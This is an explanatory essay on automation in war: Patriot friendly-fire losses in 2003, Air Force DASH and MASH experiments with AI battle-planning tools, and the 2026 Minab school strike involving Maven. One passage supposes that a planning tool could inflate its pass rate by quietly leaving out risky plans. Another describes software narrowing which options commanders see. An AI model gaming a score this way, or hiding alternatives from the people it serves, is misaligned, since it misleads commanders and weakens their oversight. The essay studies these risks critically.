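Patriot is a ground-based missile system that the U.S. Army uses against aircraft and ballistic missiles, which fly most of their course unpowered and fall steeply on their targets. Its radar tracks an object, and its computer compares the object's path and other characteristics, including whether it answers an IFF query, with stored criteria for each kind of threat. One kind is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, so a battery that detects one approaching is probably the target.

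A Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode fires only if an operator authorises it (a human in the loop), while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (a human on the loop). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, reports in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that Patriot's engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles in the 1970s. Safeguard had to operate at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit, whereas Patriot operates lower down, among aircraft.

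Hawley's early studies for the Army found the Patriot's automatic mode too "brittle" for use against aircraft because it handled unusual or ambiguous cases unreliably. The Army first told crews not to use it. In 1991, however, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because operators could not manage those interceptions by hand. Hawley thinks the war left the Army overconfident, and the Army then reduced its crews' experience and training.

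### The Tornado and the F/A-18

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado at about 18,000 feet as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. Both men aboard, Kevin Main and David Williams, died instantly. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how the battery came to classify the jet as an anti-radiation missile.

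The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, a much wider range than Iraq was likely to have, and the Tornado's descent happened to match them. The Tornado's encrypted IFF code would have prevented the mistake, but its transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not show. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

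The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed. Their training had focused on reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system rather than on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Commanders responded by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but they could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". This was supposed to give people a chance to check a target before firing.

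On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley says the officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. A battery fired at once. The interceptor switched on its own seeker, searched for a target and found a U.S. Navy F/A-18. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The Register (2004) reports that two Patriots hit his jet.

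An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this criticism hindsight, since the crews had followed their training in both cases. The standby order had added a human decision, but the person who made it did not know it was the decision to fire.

### A perfect score against missiles

Patriot was assigned to defend against ballistic missiles in the 2003 war, and it did this very well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

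The friendly losses also look small when measured against all flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down two aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties. That rate describes the danger to a pilot on one flight. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, and that rate of 18 percent describes how far an operator should trust the computer when it reports a missile.

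The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. It found that the batteries had operated largely automatically, in a way suited to heavy missile attacks, and that crews had been trained to trust the software. Encrypted IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the links between air-defence systems were weak. The Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft and more operator control, which would mean changing the software, displays and training.

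### Why rare errors can cause many of the shots

Let *N* be the number of friendly tracks for each enemy missile, *e* the share of friendly tracks that the system misreads and engages, and *h* the share of missiles that it engages. The share of all engagements that hit friends, assuming that every shot hits, is

*F* = *Ne* / (*Ne* + *h*)

Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that there are 4,000 friendly tracks for every missile, and that the system mistakes one friendly track in 10,000 for a missile and engages 90 percent of missiles. For each missile, it shoots on average at 0.4 friendly tracks and 0.9 missiles, so *F* = 0.4/1.3, or about 31 percent. A system that correctly identifies 99.99 percent of friendly aircraft would still aim nearly a third of its shots at them.

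The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common each kind of object is in the sky.

| Friendly tracks per missile | Share of engagements that hit friends |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | 31% |
| 100 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.01% |

To bring the share down to 1 percent in the crowded sky, the system would have to misidentify no more than one friendly aircraft in 440,000, which is 44 times better. Tests on a range with many targets and few friendly aircraft would not reveal the problem.

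Suppose an operator catches nine out of ten misread friendly aircraft but wrongly holds fire on one in 20 of the missiles that the system would have engaged. In the crowded sky, for every 100 missiles, the operator saves 36 aircraft and lets 4.5 more missiles through. With only one friendly track per missile, the same operator lets through 500 extra missiles for every aircraft saved. An operator who is valuable in the crowded sky is therefore a danger when there are few friendly tracks.

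These calculations assume that errors are random, but the real ones were not. The Tornado had a broken transponder and its route took it towards a battery, so any battery with the same settings might have misidentified it. The F/A-18 does not fit the formula exactly either, because the computer never classified it as a missile. The computer reported a missile where there was none, and the interceptor hit the jet instead. Still, such a false alarm is much more dangerous where many friendly aircraft are flying.

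The Vincennes had a base-rate problem too. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf region, and at that rate over 20,000 had done so in the five months since the last confirmed Iranian air attack on shipping. Few of them flew towards an American warship in the middle of a gunfight, and Iranian fighters had threatened American ships in April, so Rogers had good reason to be more worried than those figures alone would justify. But the guidance to start by labelling every flight from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" took no account of how many were airliners, and Crist ordered it corrected.

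### Supervising a machine as a skill

Hawley attributes the Patriot losses to the Army's assumption that automation would demand less of its operators, when supervising a computer is a different and harder job. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described that job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Operators who fire by hand practise the job each time, but those who supervise a computer have little to do for hours, then have to work out within a minute whether it is wrong.

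To intervene well, an operator has to know how the computer classifies tracks, which conditions cause it to make errors, and what else is flying nearby. Hawley says that the Army instead trained crews in rote drills, certified them when they could perform the steps, and moved them on before they became expert. In his view, a system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, even with a person at the console. The crews' excessive trust in the system resembles automation bias, but it came from their Army training rather than from laziness.

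Hawley had described the dangers in a 1992 working paper. After the losses, a specialist on the investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. His account is therefore more than hindsight, but it is still one expert's view, without measurements comparing well-trained supervisors with poorly trained ones.

His argument also suggests that training may not solve the problem. People are bad at staying alert when nothing happens, and Hawley doubts that he still knows what "adequately trained" means for this work. He considers it, in many respects, unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. The Army changed its training afterwards, teaching crews that the computer can be wrong and how to question its classifications. But by 2017 it had not lengthened the training much, and crews in tests still made similar mistakes when events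 did not go as expected.

### When missiles arrive too fast

The case for automatic fire is that a person may not have time to decide. Suppose a battery first gets a clear track on a ballistic missile when it is 60 kilometres away and falling at 1,500 metres a second. The crew has 40 seconds to respond. If ten missiles arrive together, the crew has four seconds for each, including the time to choose and launch an interceptor. An operator who insisted on approving every shot would fail to protect some of the defended places, however good their judgement.

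Hawley accepts this. He thinks near-autonomous operation is clearly necessary against a mass attack, and warns that operators can trust a machine too little as well as too much. After the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire, even in self-defence, without specific permission. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that to work, so the order took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop, so nobody learned what harm the order could have done.

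Speed is a stronger argument for automating interception than for automating identification. Once a crew knows that ten ballistic missiles are coming, a computer should clearly do the rest. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had trouble knowing what was coming, and a faster launch made that problem worse. A little more time does not guarantee a good human decision either, as the Vincennes shows. Fogarty's inquiry observed that naval weapons could often react faster than the ship's sensors could identify the target.

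Automatic fire is necessary in a mass attack, when a track is also more likely to be hostile, so a sensible policy is to choose the mode according to the threat. A commander can make that choice in advance, with time to think, but everyone in the chain has to know which mode the batteries are in. On 2 April, not everyone did. The system should also offer levels of control between manual and fully automatic. Hawley's main complaint about the design is that the automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence it.

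The hardest case is a mass attack while many friendly aircraft are in the same airspace. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to look like this, and still asked for more operator control.

### Patriot and friendly fire since 2003

The Board also expected a newer system, MEADS, to have absorbed Patriot by about 2015. Instead, Patriot remains the U.S. Army's primary air and missile defence system, and 18 countries operate it, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. Newer versions can also engage cruise missiles and loitering munitions (drones that circle before they attack). Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still held the authority for any Patriot shot.

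In August 2024 a Ukrainian F-16 crashed while defending against a mass Russian drone and missile attack, killing its pilot, Oleksii Mes. *F-16 fighter jet in Ukraine unlikely shot down by 'friendly fire'* (Hodunova, 2024) cites a Telegraph report that early findings suggested a Patriot had shot it down, but also a New York Times report in which American officials called this unlikely. The cause was still unclear at that point, so the crash cannot count as evidence for or against the Patriot.

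More recent losses appear to involve fighter aircraft rather than ground batteries. In March 2026 three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait while Iranian drones were reportedly entering its airspace. Officials first blamed Kuwaiti air defences, but Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that a Kuwaiti fighter may have fired the missiles. All six crew members survived. On 4 December 2026, after Iranian drone and missile launches, another American aircraft shot down a U.S. F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected safely. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* describes Central Command's findings as preliminary. If these early accounts are right, fighter crews can also mistake friendly jets for enemies when drones are in the same airspace, and taking the decision away from an automatic battery would not by itself have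 prevented these losses.

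## Battle plans written by AI in US Air Force experiments, 2025 and 2026

A Patriot operator judges one track at a time, but Air Force battle managers, who direct forces during a battle, have to decide which aircraft to send, what weapons they should carry, which tankers and jammers they need, and when each must arrive. The military calls such a plan a course of action. In 2025 the U.S. Air Force began a series of experiments, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), to test whether AI tools could help battle managers make these decisions.

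In the third experiment, the Air Force judged 97 percent of the best tool's plans workable, against 48 percent of the plans that people wrote. People typically took about 19 minutes, and the tools took less than one. The tools were clearly faster, and the best one probably wrote more workable plans than the people did. But the people faced unfamiliar problems, and a workable plan may not be worth carrying out.

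### How the experiments worked

Before testing any software, the Air Force had a model that splits command and control into 52 choices in four areas: battle command, battle planning, battle analysis and battle management. Colonel Jonathan Zall developed it in 2022, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. The DASH experiments concentrate on battle management, which has 13 choices, each feeding the next. A battle manager might decide that a radar should become a target, pick the best weapon for it, then build a plan around that weapon. Battle command is a separate area, so a tool could score perfectly on all 13 choices without being tested on it.

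Each experiment lasts about two weeks and brings software developers and battle managers together in Las Vegas. Henley (2025) describes the method in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, written for an Air Force public affairs office. Battle managers first worked through a simulated battle with their ordinary tools to set a baseline, then faced a similar battle with the new software. They had more practice by the second battle, which may explain a little of the improvement.

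In May 2026 the Air Force linked three of the steps in a larger event, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH).

| Event | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Decide what could be done about an object | Decisions seven times faster with the tools | Tools' error rate about the same as people's |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Ten plans in about 8 seconds, against three in about 16 minutes | Error rate about the same as people's; one tool about 70% valid |
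| DASH-3, September 2025 | Write whole courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | 97% workable for the best tool, 48% for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in a chain | One captain reported five or six tasks in the time of one | Analysis still under way when the Air Force announced the results |

### DASH-2: fast plans with subtle faults

Major General Robert Claude gave the figures of eight seconds and 16 minutes in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), which work out to about 400 times as many plans per second for the machines. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiments, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that the machines' recommendations were 16 times faster. The two officers may have been timing different things, since a crew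 still has to read the options and choose one.

Claude also said that some of the plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said that a tool might, for example, pair a target with a heat-seeking weapon without allowing for cloud that would hide the heat from the weapon's sensor. A reviewer would have to think of checking the weather to catch such a mistake.

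According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software was about as accurate as people. The department also says that changing one algorithm would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90, though the higher figure is an estimate rather than a test result.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 30 percent were faulty, each problem would have about 90 faulty solutions. Spending 30 seconds on each of the 300 would take a person two and a half hours. In practice nobody reads such a list to the end, so the tools ranked their own recommendations, and the ranking determines which ones a person sees.

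### DASH-3: whom the best tool beat

Battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain took part in DASH-3, alongside six company teams and one Air Force team. Some problems were familiar, such as planning an airstrike. Others were less familiar, such as working out how to investigate a strange electromagnetic signal or protect a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

Ohlund listed several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Most of the participants had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and cyber forces. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants were used to classified networks and real performance data, but in the experiment they had unclassified approximations. The organisers also deliberately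 put them under time pressure.

The people and the tools received the same briefing, about 20 pages ranging from the commander's intent to spreadsheets showing how likely each missile was to defeat a given target. People often forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company with the best tool had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages so that its software could use them. Its staff therefore deserve some of the credit for the 97 percent. In a war the briefing would keep changing, and somebody would have to prepare each new version for the software.

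Comparing the best of several tools with typical human performance also overstates the tools' advantage. If seven equally good tools each wrote workable plans 90 percent of the time, and assessors judged 33 plans from each, the chance that at least one tool would score 97 percent or more by luck would be about two in three. The published accounts do not give the actual number of plans, and the winning company's careful preparation is a better explanation than luck alone. Even a true rate of 90 percent would be far above the human rate of 48 percent.

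The unfamiliar problems make the human score harder to interpret. The Air Force expects future battles to involve all the services, so 48 percent may be a realistic measure of how well its planners would handle such battles today. It is a much weaker guide to how experienced planners would do on problems they know, and the experiment did not show that a tool would outperform them.

### What "viable and tactically valid" leaves out

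The Air Force called a plan that passed "viable and tactically valid". Henley does not define the phrase in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, but Ohlund says there that the tools considered risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and routes. This and the faults Claude described suggest that a plan passed if its forces were available, could arrive in time and carried weapons that would work.

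Suppose a Navy ship has lost power off a hostile coast. One plan sends eight fighters, two tankers and a jamming aircraft to protect it until a tug arrives. A second protects it equally well but takes its fighters from an air base, leaving the base without cover. A third takes the sailors off by helicopter and abandons the ship. All three could be workable, and a pass-or-fail test would score them equally. The choice between them depends on what the ship is worth, how many aircrew the commander would risk for it, and whether a fight over it could widen the war. The commander has to settle those questions, and the 97 percent figure is not evidence of how well a machine would settle them.

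A tool can also raise its percentage by leaving out risky plans. Suppose it has eight plans that are sure to work and two unusual ones, each with an even chance of working. If it submits all ten, it should score about 90 percent. If it leaves out the unusual ones, it scores 100, but the commander never sees two ideas that a staff might not have had. There is no sign that any DASH team did this, but companies competing on the percentage would have a reason to. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, warns against relying too heavily on numbers in AI-aided planning and cites the record of Robert McNamara, whose department counted bodies in Vietnam.

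Weather was a known weakness of the tools after DASH-2, but the DASH-3 simulator could not fully model it, and the organisers manually announced effects such as a closed airfield. The 97 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that the tools would no longer send a heat-seeking weapon into cloud.

Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that a later DASH experiment changed the rules of engagement partway through. Ohlund says the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer". Such problems are closer to command and also harder to score, because experienced officers may agree that two plans would both work but disagree about which is better.

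### Thirteen steps at 97 percent

Writing the course of action is only one of the 13 steps in battle management. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the whole chain succeeds with probability

*P* = *pⁿ*

If each of 13 steps succeeds 97 percent of the time (*p* = 0.97, *n* = 13), the whole chain would succeed about 67 percent of the time (*P* ≈ 0.67). For the whole chain to succeed 97 percent of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.8 percent of the time.

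This is only an illustration, because nobody has reported 97 percent for the other 12 steps, and real steps are not independent. If they were, people who succeeded at each step only 48 percent of the time would complete all 13 about once in 14,000 attempts. Battle managers plainly do better than that, and part of the reason must be that they notice a mistake at one step and repair it at the next. If people or software caught four out of every five errors before they did any harm, a chain of 13 steps with 97 percent success at each would succeed about 92 percent of the time.

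Linking steps can also create new errors. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, imagine a system in which separate programs plan the supplies, the strike and the intelligence collection for one operation. Each plan is sound by itself, but the plans assume different timetables and positions for the same forces. Testing each program separately would not reveal the conflict. Human staffs often find such conflicts while talking to each other, and an automated chain removes some of those conversations. An error can also seem more certain as it passes along the chain, because each program treats the previous one's output as settled.

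MASH could have measured how errors build up when AI tools work in sequence. Tools from different companies recommended actions against a target, ranked the forces that could carry them out, and built a plan around each match. If each step succeeded independently 97 percent of the time, about 91 percent of the final plans would be sound. A lower share would suggest that the handoffs between tools were adding errors, and a higher share that later steps were correcting earlier ones. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund reported faster decisions but described them as "initial trends" and did not give the share of plans that were workable.

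### Wider tests of a command system

Richard and colleagues list eight criteria for judging whether command and control is effective. The published DASH and MASH results cover a small part of what those criteria describe.

| Criterion | Question it asks | DASH and MASH results |
|---|---|---|
| Information quality | Is the picture of the battle accurate, complete and relevant? | No figures |
| Situational awareness | Does the commander have an accurate, current understanding? | No figures |
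| Understanding | Does the commander grasp what events mean for the operation? | No figures |
| Shared awareness | Do shifts, levels of command and allies have a consistent picture? | No figures |
| Decision quality | Are decisions appropriate and correct? | Share of plans judged workable |
| Decision timeliness | Do decisions come in time? | Large gains in speed |
| Synchronisation | Do actions and resources fit together? | Possibly included in the judgement of each plan |
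| Calibrated trust and oversight | Do people rely on the system only as far as it deserves, and can they override it? | Participants' comments |

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, began as a sceptic and came to trust the tools more. She called some of their output "about 80% solutions", a good foundation that needed work. Growing trust is desirable only if the tools are reliable. Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates rise when a system becomes more reliable, but also when approving becomes routine. They recommend recording when and why operators reject a recommendation.

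The word "appropriate" in the decision-quality criterion could cover whether a mission is worth carrying out, but assessors would still need a way to judge that. They could ask experienced commanders to rate plans without telling them whether a person or a program wrote each one. But the ratings would measure how far a tool agrees with those commanders, who might share a mistake.

### AI as a generator of options

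Some of the strongest arguments for these tools do not depend on their being good at command. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, think software should never make military decisions but could be valuable as an "option generator". People under stress may fix on one course of action, believe they have only two choices, or lose track of incoming information. Software could show them more options, with the arguments for and against each. French and Lindsay insist that it must never offer only one, because people would treat a single recommendation as authoritative.

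Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in DASH-2, explained why this might help. When he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of the RC-135, a reconnaissance plane. The exercise made him consider using a satellite or another space system instead, which might do the job without putting the plane in danger.

An option generator can also make more mistakes than a system that acts on its own and still be useful, because discarding a good plan does little harm when there are plenty of others. But the reviewer must recognise the faulty plans. Suppose a tool writes 100 plans, 30 of them faulty, and the reviewer keeps all the good ones. A reviewer who catches nine out of ten faulty plans is left with 73 plans, about 4 percent of them faulty. If the reviewer catches only half, about 18 percent of the remaining plans are faulty.

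The DASH-3 participants wrote workable plans less than half the time, so they may not have been ideal reviewers of plans for ships and cyber forces. Finding a fault is often easier than writing a faultless plan, but experiments described by French and Lindsay show that people can check less carefully when software helps them. In a flight simulator study from the late 1990s, participants without a computer aid noticed 97 percent of certain problems, while those with an aid that failed to report the problems noticed 59 percent. In a smaller study from 1992, three-quarters of the crews with an automated checklist followed its advice to shut down the less damaged of two engines. A quarter of the crews with a paper checklist did the same.

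French and Lindsay also use the Vincennes as an example of people trusting a computer too much, but a sailor, not Aegis, mislabeled the aircraft as an F-14. The laboratory studies support their argument better.

### Options the commander never sees

A commander can be offered several options without having a real choice. For example, three versions of the same airstrike would satisfy French and Lindsay's rule against offering only one option. War on the Rocks (2026) calls this danger a "triage trap", in which software decides which alternatives a commander sees. It differs from automation bias because the commander may weigh every visible option carefully and never learn that a better one existed.

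MASH's planning tool received a list of matched actions and forces, then added the support that each match needed. If an earlier tool had not suggested waiting, warning the enemy or sending a rescue team, the planning tool could not build a plan around that action. According to Henley, that earlier step determines which actions are possible, permissible and desirable. Fuel and distance can show whether an action is possible, but someone has to decide what is desirable, and in MASH part of that decision comes before the commander sees anything.

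Human staffs narrow choices too. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Ohlund compares the software to a good staff officer who prepares a "menu of decisions" for a general. Mucheberger, for example, tends to think first of the RC-135, and a tool that knows every service's equipment might offer a wider choice than he would. But a general can ask an officer what was left out, and different officers tend to leave out different things. If every headquarters uses the same software, they may all miss the same option. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) call this problem "algorithmic monoculture" in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*.

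In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Ohlund describes a human on the loop as someone who makes the final decisions after the computer has made, sorted and ranked all the recommendations. By the more common definition, that person is in the loop. Neither label shows that the commander, though still responsible for choosing well, might not be able to explain why an option was missing. This is becoming a practical problem. Richard and colleagues report that in June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, which is meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options.

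The Air Force could easily test whether the tool narrows the options crews consider. Crews could write down their own options before seeing the tool's, and assessors could count the kinds of action missing from each list. The DASH experiments already include an unaided baseline, which provides half of this comparison. Counting individual plans does not help, because 300 plans may be the same strike with different combinations of tanker and route.

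### Time saved and skill lost

Zall hopes that software will do most of the calculation and leave people more time for moral decisions and creative solutions. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, similarly expects commanders and staffs to spend less time assembling information and more time interpreting it. They will not gain that time if commanders respond to faster planning by ordering more missions. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager at MASH, said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could do five or six in that time with the tool, or roughly one every ten minutes. The team got much more done but did not gain time to think about any one decision. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, argues that the scarce resource in a headquarters is now the willingness to say no.

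Planners may also lose the ability to write or criticise a plan without help. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat draw on the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who thought a good commander could quickly grasp a confused situation and see what mattered. They argue that officers develop this ability by repeatedly making their own judgements, and that it weakens when they habitually accept a machine's. French and Lindsay have the same worry about moral judgement, which they also think people have to practise.

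Their best example is the U.S. Naval Academy, which stopped requiring students to learn navigation by the stars after satellite navigation became standard, then brought the requirement back. Sailors needed a fallback if an enemy jammed the satellite signals, and knowing the old method helped them notice errors in the new one. Likewise, an officer who has built many plans by hand may be quicker to ask whether a heat-seeking weapon will work through cloud.

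The argument that battle planners will lose skills by using AI tools still rests mostly on analogy. Mucheberger's experience suggests that using the tools could even teach some skills. Planners scored 48 percent on problems outside their training, so they have less skill to lose there than on the airstrikes they already know how to plan. A two-week experiment is too short to show whether planners gain or lose skill overall. The Air Force could find out by repeating its unaided baseline with the same crews after they had used the tools for a year.

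## The strike on the school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military force, and it was still on the American target list as an IRGC facility.

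Planners had put the list together with the Maven Smart System, software that can do in minutes a job that used to take hours of staff work. The DASH tools had shown similar gains in speed, but in exercises, where faulty plans harmed no one. At Minab the plan was based on faulty information, and neither the software nor the people who handled the target caught the error.

### An account from unnamed officials

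The Pentagon began a full investigation in March. Its report was still unpublished on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The most detailed account of what went wrong comes from officials involved in the investigation, who spoke to reporters anonymously. Hindustan Times ran this reporting and credited it to Bloomberg, and the Los Angeles Times ran it as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*.

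These officials have seen evidence that outsiders have not, but they told the reporters they could not share all of it. They may also have had their own views about who was to blame. Some of what they described has independent support. Anyone can check the building's history on commercial satellite images, and human rights investigators have examined the strike. The claims about what Maven did with the target, and what its users expected of it, rest on the officials' word.

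Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the missiles were American, the officials said. By 11 March The New York Times had reported a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). In July members of Congress demanded the full findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military had put off a related review of its intelligence. The officials told Bloomberg that the main report had been all but complete for several months.

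Counts of the dead vary. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children, while Iranian authorities reported at least 175 early on. ABC Color's *Misión ONU pide investigar posibles crímenes de guerra y de lesa humanidad* (2026), describing a United Nations inquiry's report, gives a combined toll of 179, including 123 children, for the school strike and a second American strike the same day.

### How a school kept a military classification

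The school building was once inside the IRGC compound. Satellite images examined by Amnesty International show that a wall was built between the school and the compound between 2013 and 2016 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). The school was still less than 100 yards from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.

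American intelligence had classified the site as a military compound years earlier, and nobody corrected the entry. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and logged remarks about it, but in a system not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. Human Rights Watch, citing The New York Times, says that in 2026 officers at Central Command, which ran the war, worked out the missiles' coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

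An officer on the Vincennes could have read the airliner's true altitude on the console in front of him, but the planners at Central Command seem to have had no such display. Someone had written the warning they needed in the other system, and they would have had to know that system existed and search it to find the warning. They could also have found out by looking at a recent photograph.

The missiles seem to have landed where they were aimed. Amnesty International found that guided weapons struck the school building directly, along with 12 structures in the neighbouring compound. The Minab strike would therefore have scored highly on a test of how close each missile landed to its aiming point.

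### Maven and the list

Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data into one picture that commanders and their staffs can use for everything from choosing targets to directing forces. Brennan (2026), a U.S. Air Force lieutenant colonel who has held a command, adds in *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that Anthropic's language model Claude provided a further "reasoning layer" within Maven.

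*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that, before 2026, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This hundredfold reduction in staff also leaves far fewer people who might recognise a place, remember a note in another system, or have time to ask why a naval base has a soccer pitch.

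In the last days of February, the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming air assault, and Pentagon officials had to find strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The IRGC's naval arm was high on Central Command's list. Staff entered the Minab site, still under its old classification, into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day.

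In earlier wars, staffs spent hours preparing target lists, including working out how each target served the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, they used Maven to do much of this in several minutes. A target then goes through further stages, which the military calls the "kill chain" and which traditionally involve intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. The officials said the order for a mass assault also shortened the time for settling the final list. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

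The military had a reason to strike so many targets at once, because Iran could have moved or fired its weapons after a smaller first attack. But the need for speed on the day does not explain the failure to check a fixed building beforehand. The building had stood for at least a decade and had been a school for most of that time.

### The staff who could have checked

After an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in August 2021, the Biden administration built up Pentagon teams whose job was to look for civilians near targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of them. According to people with direct knowledge, the cuts shrank several teams by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people in all, and left Central Command with one of the ten people on its team.

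Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the remaining staff out of planning and operations. Such reviews had become routine, though no rule required them. A reviewer would have mapped the civilian surroundings, estimated how many civilians were present and suggested strikes that put fewer of them at risk. It is unclear from the Los Angeles Times account whether a review would have exposed the mistake. A reviewer who mapped the surroundings from recent images would probably at least have asked about the playground, but one working from the same old record would have had no reason to.

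Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged." He said that software that merely copies what the military already does can speed up such errors. The Minab strike supports his view. The false assumption predated Maven, and a staff working from paper files could have made the same mistake. That staff would have taken longer to go through the list, giving people more chances to notice the error, though they had also had plenty of chances in the years before the war.

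### What Maven's users expected

The officials said some people at Central Command relied too much on Maven because they expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this.

According to the Los Angeles Times, Palantir says that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software caused the mistake. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but added that users of such tools often come to expect things that the contract does not promise.

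Palantir could be right that the software did what the contract required even if the officials are right about how people used it. If the officials are right, people trusted the absence of warnings, which is reassuring only if the software was looking for the problem. That would be automation bias. Patriot crews made a related mistake in 2003 when they trusted a label on their screens.

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that debates about military AI go wrong when people use one term for very different systems. They separate software that processes intelligence from software that recommends targets, since each has its own weaknesses. The distinction fits the Minab strike, for which planners used Maven to recommend targets. Some of them seem to have assumed that it was also checking the intelligence. Wood and colleagues also describe MetaConstellation, another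 Palantir product, which can send automatic alerts, but only when user-defined conditions are met. If Maven's alerts work similarly, somebody would first have had to write a rule such as "warn me if nobody has confirmed this site in two years".

After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. Such checks were therefore technically possible within months, so their absence in February looks more like a result of what the customer had asked for. Lewis says militaries rarely request features for preventing civilian harm, "so they don't get them."

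### The United Nations finding on verification

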